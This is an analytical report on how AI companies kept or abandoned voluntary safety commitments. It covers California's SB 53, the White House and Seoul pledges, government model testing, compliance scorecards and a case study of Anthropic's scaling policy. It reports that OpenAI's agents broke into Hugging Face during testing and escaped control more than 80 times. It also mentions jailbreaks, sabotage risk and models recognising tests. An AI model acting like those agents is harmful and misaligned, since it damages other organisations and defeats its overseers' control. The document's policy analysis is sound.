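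Critics who read the framework disagreed that it was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The dispute suggests that vague drafting gives a company considerable protection. The company in this case also had the chance to use the report announcing the model to explain what it had meant.

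Anthropic avoided this kind of dispute by splitting its promises between two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project's publication, Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the older, voluntary policy. Anthropic describes the new framework as public documentation that addresses the legal requirements.

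The fines are too small to explain this. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation with about 26 minutes of revenue. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would hurt it much more, because its reputation depends heavily on keeping them. More detailed rules are easier to break by accident, so a law that holds companies to whatever rules they write, without setting a minimum standard for those rules, rewards them for writing less.

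Gallagher sees the split as Anthropic minimising its legal commitments, and expects other companies to copy it. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic would have removed promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy if SB 53 had applied to it, and that having two documents let the company keep them. Both readings are probably right. The public gets a more ambitious policy than it otherwise would, but California can't use SB 53 to enforce the ambitious part.

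Older laws may reach further than SB 53. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

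A court has yet to judge these allegations. If the state wins on the claim about misleading assurances, it won't matter much which document a company puts a promise in. A developer that breaks a voluntary policy while telling customers it still follows that policy could be liable under ordinary consumer law. A developer that openly withdraws the promise first would be much safer.

SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The models were still in testing, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. The Seoul text had asked for risk assessments before and during training, "as appropriate". In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require monitoring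 for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

### Outside testing

The July 2023 White House commitments included "internal and external red-teaming", meaning that people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies were to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication and bias, among other things, and publish the results for each significant new release. They would choose the outside testers themselves. They promised to share information with governments but did not commit to handing over a model before its release.

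The commitments about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one of the examples. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new model that only matched GPT-4. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. The commitments would soon cover most new models from the leading companies if it meant July 2023, but only models more powerful than all earlier ones if it meant the day of release.

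When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the definition. In the September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a promise applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some scale, and a company whose own best scores 70 releases one that scores 85. The new model falls under the September definition but not the July one. The change was probably necessary, because most of the newcomers were well behind GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little.

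The White House loosened other wording at the same time. Testing now had to be consistent with privacy laws and "contractual obligations", and companies had to consider each danger only where it was relevant to the model's capabilities and use. The White House also added that different companies have different responsibilities. The September signatories therefore made weaker promises, though these covered a larger share of their models.

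Government testers gained access to models through separate agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone got around them. This is considerably more access than the 2023 text promised. But officials did not block releases under the agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies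 agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject. He had planned to sign a draft that went further on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30. Politico, quoted by Semafor, described this as the industry's "latest victory" in avoiding heavier oversight.

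Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

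Officials finished the detailed framework in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The administration declined to publish the framework. People briefed on it told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, a company's own employees would have only limited access to the model, a new restriction on developers' internal use of unreleased models.

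| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Order and framework, June to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | The company and outsiders it chooses | The government |
| What for | Biology, hacking, self-replication, bias and more | Mainly hacking and national security |
| Which models | Those beyond the industry frontier | Closed models that the government designates |
| Who sees the results | The public, with some exceptions | The government, with assessments shared with developers as appropriate |
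| Legal force | None | None on paper |

Over three years, outside testing became more intrusive and less public. In 2023, anyone could check whether a company had published its test results. By 2026 the test was classified, and outsiders could not yet read the framework that set its rules. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller developers.

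The last row of the table may understate the government's power. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center leans left and opposes the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the framework a de facto licensing regime. If they are right, comparing the texts misses the most important change, because the order expressly ruled out licensing.

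The voluntary agreements probably made the order easier to design, since CAISI already knew how to test unreleased models. But they may not have caused it, because both the May agreements and the June order followed from officials' alarm over Mythos in April.

### Whether voluntary practice prepared the law or capped it

Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would help or hinder regulation. The White House intended them to help. Its text called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

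There is a good case that this happened with safety frameworks. Legislators can more easily require a document that most leading developers already publish, because no company can plausibly say that it is impossible to write. Even Gallagher, who thinks the resulting laws are too weak, writes that getting anything passed required working with the industry's existing approach. SB 53 also added what the frameworks couldn't supply, such as penalties for misleading statements, a duty to report serious incidents to the state, and whistleblower protections.

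The opposing claim is that legislators required only what companies were already doing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised SB 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law demanded little new from developers that already had detailed frameworks. It mattered most for those with a poor framework or none, and for any tempted to abandon theirs quietly.

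It is harder to show that the frameworks caused the low standard. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks, so the frameworks hadn't satisfied most legislators. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. He did not base the veto on companies already handling the problem. Opposition from developers and investors seems to explain the weaker laws better than complacency does, although the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that complacency could have contributed.

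Some people think the low standard is an advantage. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best safeguards, so a law that lets developers choose them will stay useful longer. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but would give the job to an independent body, as the United States does with accounting rules. OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident suggests that the first version of a law need not be final. The request is only modest evidence against a cap, because OpenAI asked for rules about a type of incident that it had already disclosed and was changing its practices to prevent.

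The frameworks probably made a disclosure law easier to pass and determined much of its form. The evidence that they prevented a stronger law is weak.

Congress could still override state AI laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily override some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the draft appeared in the same week as OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 would override state laws without any federal requirement to have a safety framework. If Congress followed those recommendations and the override covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, American developers would again be free to decide whether to publish a framework, as they were in 2023.

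## Scoring whether companies kept their word

Drafters can repeat a promise in one document after another for years without any company keeping it. Several groups have therefore checked what companies did after making these promises, or at least what they published about it. The most detailed check covers the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments

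*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories: seven companies that signed in July 2023, eight that joined in September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The White House text contains eight commitments but rarely explains what would count as keeping them. The researchers split the text into 30 short excerpts, such as "advancing privacy", and wrote a test for each. A company got one point if its documents showed that it passed the test and none if they didn't.

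The researchers counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and test, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree 50% of the time.

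OpenAI's result on protecting model weights shows how the method works.

| What the company promised | What OpenAI's documents showed | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To keep the weights in a secure environment | Secure research environments that protect the weights | 1 |
| To give access only to staff who need it | An internal service that controls access to the weights | 1 |
| To run a programme for detecting insider threats | Nothing | 0 |

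OpenAI therefore scored 67%. Anthropic got the same score for a different pair of safeguards. It described an insider-risk programme, but got no point for access because its policy discussed access controls without specifically mentioning weights. OpenAI's zero for insider risk doesn't show that it has no such programme, since a company might keep one quiet to avoid helping the people it is trying to catch.

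The average company scored 53% across all eight commitments (52% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30.

| Commitment | Tests | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
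| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The first and last rows are somewhat too high because they include points given by default. Half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them the full four points for marking such content. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Palantir also got full marks for protecting weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. The paper's headline figure of 17% for that commitment excludes those points. Without the 35 default points, companies passed 221 of the remaining 445 tests, or just under half.

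The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%. This resembles the electric utilities' climate programme, in which only the early joiners had lower emissions, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's business better. The White House had written the commitments with frontier developers in mind, and the September group included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce. Inflection's score supports their view, since the company signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%. Membership earned them two points for information sharing, which accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between them and the other signatories.

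Vague wording made some promises easy to keep. The White House commitments included rewards for outsiders who find flaws. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the view of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, that even a programme that excluded many problems with models would arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered rewards that didn't cover jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly.

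Vague promises also make the scores depend heavily on the scorer. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points and wrote that the programme had expanded to include such problems. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, or the scorers may have read the same rules differently. Wang and colleagues were generous about some other promises. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were strict about the promise to help citizens understand AI, and no company got that point. A $2 million fund for AI education from Microsoft and OpenAI didn't qualify because it covered what AI can do but not its limitations or impact.

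### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is much easier to check. After four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them original signatories. The six original signatories not counted were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The figure of ten slightly overstates compliance, because METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's first version as a draft.

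A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise, which also covered risk thresholds. But it found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework nearly sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have one that the public can't read, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for the regulator.

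*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the contents of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so companies could triple the median score by copying the best parts of one another's frameworks.

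Companies could get these low grades without breaking their promises. The Seoul text didn't require them to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, and Cohere kept its promise to publish. The grades on thresholds are more relevant, because the signatories had specifically promised to set them. No company scored even 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

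Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute's index also considered what they did, but relied partly on the companies' answers. It describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own survey response as the source. The index gives OpenAI's framework a C+ and Meta's a C-, so Meta may have finished sooner partly because it promised less.

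### How the safety grades have moved

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has published four editions of its index. A panel of experts grades companies on their overall safety practices, including many they never promised. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The two latest editions compare as follows.

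| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
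| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The leading companies have improved since 2024, but four companies slipped in the latest edition and only Meta rose. OpenAI fell only slightly. Its score is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the index gives its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. The summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the declines. Openness may also have affected the scores, since Meta answered the institute's questionnaire and xAI didn't.

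One decline is directly connected to earlier promises. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, a change Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Checking only whether companies follow their current policies would not reveal this change. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that made frameworks less specific. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

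### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A new team called Superalignment was to lead the work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1% or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

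The promise contained a number but no timetable. Quartz quotes one of Fortune's sources as saying OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023. On the more lenient reading, it owed the team 5 units a year, or a little over 4 in the ten months before it disbanded the team. If the New Yorker's percentages refer to the same 100 units, the team got 1 or 2 units, less than half what it was due. OpenAI could have argued that it meant to deliver most of the computing power later, but that became much harder to believe after it disbanded the team.

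This shortfall couldn't affect OpenAI's score on the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research with its Preparedness Framework. The computing pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments, so the two results are compatible. They show how a company can lead a ranking based on its own documents while, according to insiders, badly missing a promise that only insiders could check.

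An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have settled the matter without leaks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors are allowed to inspect. The chemical industry's auditors, for example, checked management systems, and emissions didn't noticeably improve.

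### Whether companies keep the promises that suit them

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and their search for evidence went back to January 2023, six months before the first signing. Some points rest on even older work, which can't have resulted from a promise made in 2023. Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a document from 2019, and two of Meta's points, for an AI course and a climate partnership, cite documents from 2022.

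The safety index allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul but published nothing, scores almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign. Mistral signed and scores slightly below DeepSeek, which didn't. The index gives some credit for signing, so the signatories' practices may be a little worse than their scores suggest. Four companies are far too few to measure an effect, but signing alone doesn't seem to have made much difference. Companies that signed and published mostly score higher, though they may have cared more about safety to begin with.

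A common explanation is that companies keep the promises that are good for business. The White House commitment on public reporting is a fairly clean test of this, because each part requires only a published statement about a model, and some statements help sell the model more than others. The table shows how many companies made each statement, counted from Wang and colleagues' scores.

| What companies reported | Six Frontier Model Forum members | Ten other companies |
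| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 6 | 10 |
| Inappropriate uses | 6 | 9 |
| Limitations | 5 | 7 |
| Appropriate uses | 5 | 7 |
| Societal risks | 4 | 3 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 3 | 2 |

The ten other companies fit the explanation well. All of them advertised what their models could do, and none published evaluations of severe safety risks, though some may have had none to publish because their products were less likely to pose these risks. The pattern is much weaker among the six Forum members, five of which published safety evaluations. Those evaluations may also be good for a frontier developer's business, because customers and officials want them. But if every kept promise counts as good for business, the explanation can't be proved wrong and so explains little.

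The security score is harder to explain by business interests. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so most companies have a strong commercial reason to protect them, yet this commitment got the lowest score, 23%. The most likely reason is that companies protect their weights but disclose little about how. If so, business interests still explain the score, but by giving companies a reason to withhold details. The score would then be a poor guide to how safe the weights are.

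How much a company must give up to keep a promise seems to be a better predictor of whether it will do so than the promise's commercial benefit. Most Seoul signatories published a framework, which takes some staff time. OpenAI apparently didn't hand over the fifth of its computing power it had promised, which it could have used for products, and four leading developers have retreated from promises to pause. Mistral and Z.ai are exceptions because they failed even to publish a framework. The index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks a framework is meant to address, so the company may never have seen much point in writing one.

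## Case report: Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has left the fullest record of any developer that has retreated from a promise to pause. It keeps every edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, from September 2023 to the current version 3.4, and several of its employees have argued in public about what the early editions meant.

### The 2023 policy, step by step

The policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs.

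| Level | Models at this level | What Anthropic promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, its model at the time) | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and release only if expert testers can't get seriously dangerous help from the model |
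| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | To define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and also whenever a model had grown fourfold in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It wanted the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. If Anthropic tested the model at 9 units and found nothing, the fourfold rule would require another test at 36, which is past the warning level but still below 60.

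The draft test for autonomy had five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm or secretly altering an open model's behaviour. The model got ten attempts at each task and needed only one success to pass it, and passing half the tasks would trigger a warning. This was deliberately cautious, since a model that succeeded in only 10% of attempts at a task would still have about a 65% chance of passing it.

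If an alarm went off and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would put them in place and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the alarm proved false, it would write better tests and carry on, but after a real one it would resume only when it had defined the next level and put the security in place. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. Anthropic summarised this as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

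The pause was meant to be an incentive, because a company that can't train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. When it announced the policy, Anthropic hoped that if all frontier developers adopted the same rule, they would create a "race to the top", in which one developer's safer practices push its competitors to adopt them. It also hoped to give policymakers useful ideas.

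Looking back in 2026, Anthropic listed two further aims. It had wanted to use a model's crossing of a threshold as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It had also hoped that by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

### What the policy changed inside the company

By 2025 the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below. With Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the model wouldn't significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the danger was real.

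The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, mainly because the work required coordination across many teams. The classifiers had to work in every product, including versions of Claude that partners sold. They cost money to run and sometimes blocked harmless requests, so somebody had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who deserved an exemption. The teams responsible had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal that nobody could quietly drop.

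Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth so much effort. He also thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to put more people and money into security, especially into limiting how much data could leave its systems, but staff were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard was for.

This is the best evidence in the case that a public commitment changed what a developer did, because it comes from someone who worked on the safeguards and can describe what probably would not have happened without the commitment. However, he is judging his own project. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might eventually have built them without the policy, perhaps later or with more gaps.

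Anthropic also changed some requirements shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May 2025, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

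Smaller breaches also led to looser rules. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and designed the tests in one area without the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had created much risk. The new edition of the policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin.

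In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the policy because its requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. Anthropic disclosed every change, and each had a sensible explanation. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was learning from experience or adjusting the rules to fit what it could manage, and it was probably doing some of both.

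### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, as the first section described, which ruined the plan to use them as an alarm. A company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous can't easily convince a government that it is. Second, federal action on AI safety was slow, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

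Karnofsky's account shows that the third problem was close. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once they did. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting Anthropic's products so much that the effect would be similar. So the promise to pause, which had been a small burden until then, was likely to become an extremely heavy one.

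Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would have met them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund write that the company also had a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a pause.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a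 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still got an analysis, but the company no longer had to reach any particular conclusion.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, pursue unconventional security projects and publish what it finds. Its much stronger recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its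 own.

The new version also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but that are explicitly not hard commitments. Karnofsky thinks such goals motivate staff best when they are ambitious but achievable, whereas the old policy worked backwards from whatever would make the risk low.

The early results are good. By April, Anthropic had launched its security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In February, it had set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with outside searches that ran from April to September. The goal was measurable, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence of reaching it, but the company both chose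 the goal and judged whether it had been met.

The regular Risk Reports are probably the most useful addition. They cover all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 50 pages on the danger that models might act against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and it includes a review by Claude of the report's argument. METR has questioned the reports' methodology, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

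Anthropic had to get outside review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the public version left out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers would then see a nearly complete version and publish their criticisms. Anthropic said it was already running trials of such reviews for weaker models, but it didn't commit to continuing them.

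An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
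| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the situation Anthropic seems to expect, a close race with at least one careless rival, and Anthropic promises no delay in that case. The condition in the second row is also hard to meet. If there are five such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having contained the risk, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five have. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about work its rivals do in private. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as signalling intentions rather than solving the coordination problem.

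Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the changes went in both directions. In April it clarified that it might pause even when nothing in the appendix required it. The current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Later that month it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy. The trust can now request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company would be evaluating its own work.

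In July Anthropic reduced the number of people guaranteed a fully uncensored Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also tightened its definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of progress. For example, if improvements normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would mean multiplying it by 81. Anthropic has decided that the second test isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough to keep the overall pace the same. AI could therefore do much of Anthropic's research before the company had to commission an outside review.

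### Whether it had been a promise

Critics argue that Anthropic's staff described the old policy as binding and that people relied on this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, so that they couldn't give in to later temptation. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who told a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read it. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them.

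Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example but largely accepts the wider criticism. He writes that much of the first text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted badly.

There is less evidence about who relied on the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, accused Anthropic of using it to recruit people who worried about safety. Thomas replied that it had "definitely played some role", but that an earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI had mattered more. Karnofsky accepts that the complaint is probably partly true, but has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made plans because of it.

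He defends the policy as a first attempt that he always expected to change a great deal. He says its main purpose was to prepare the way for regulation, and that he never counted on one company pausing alone. He concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. The documents support some of this defence.

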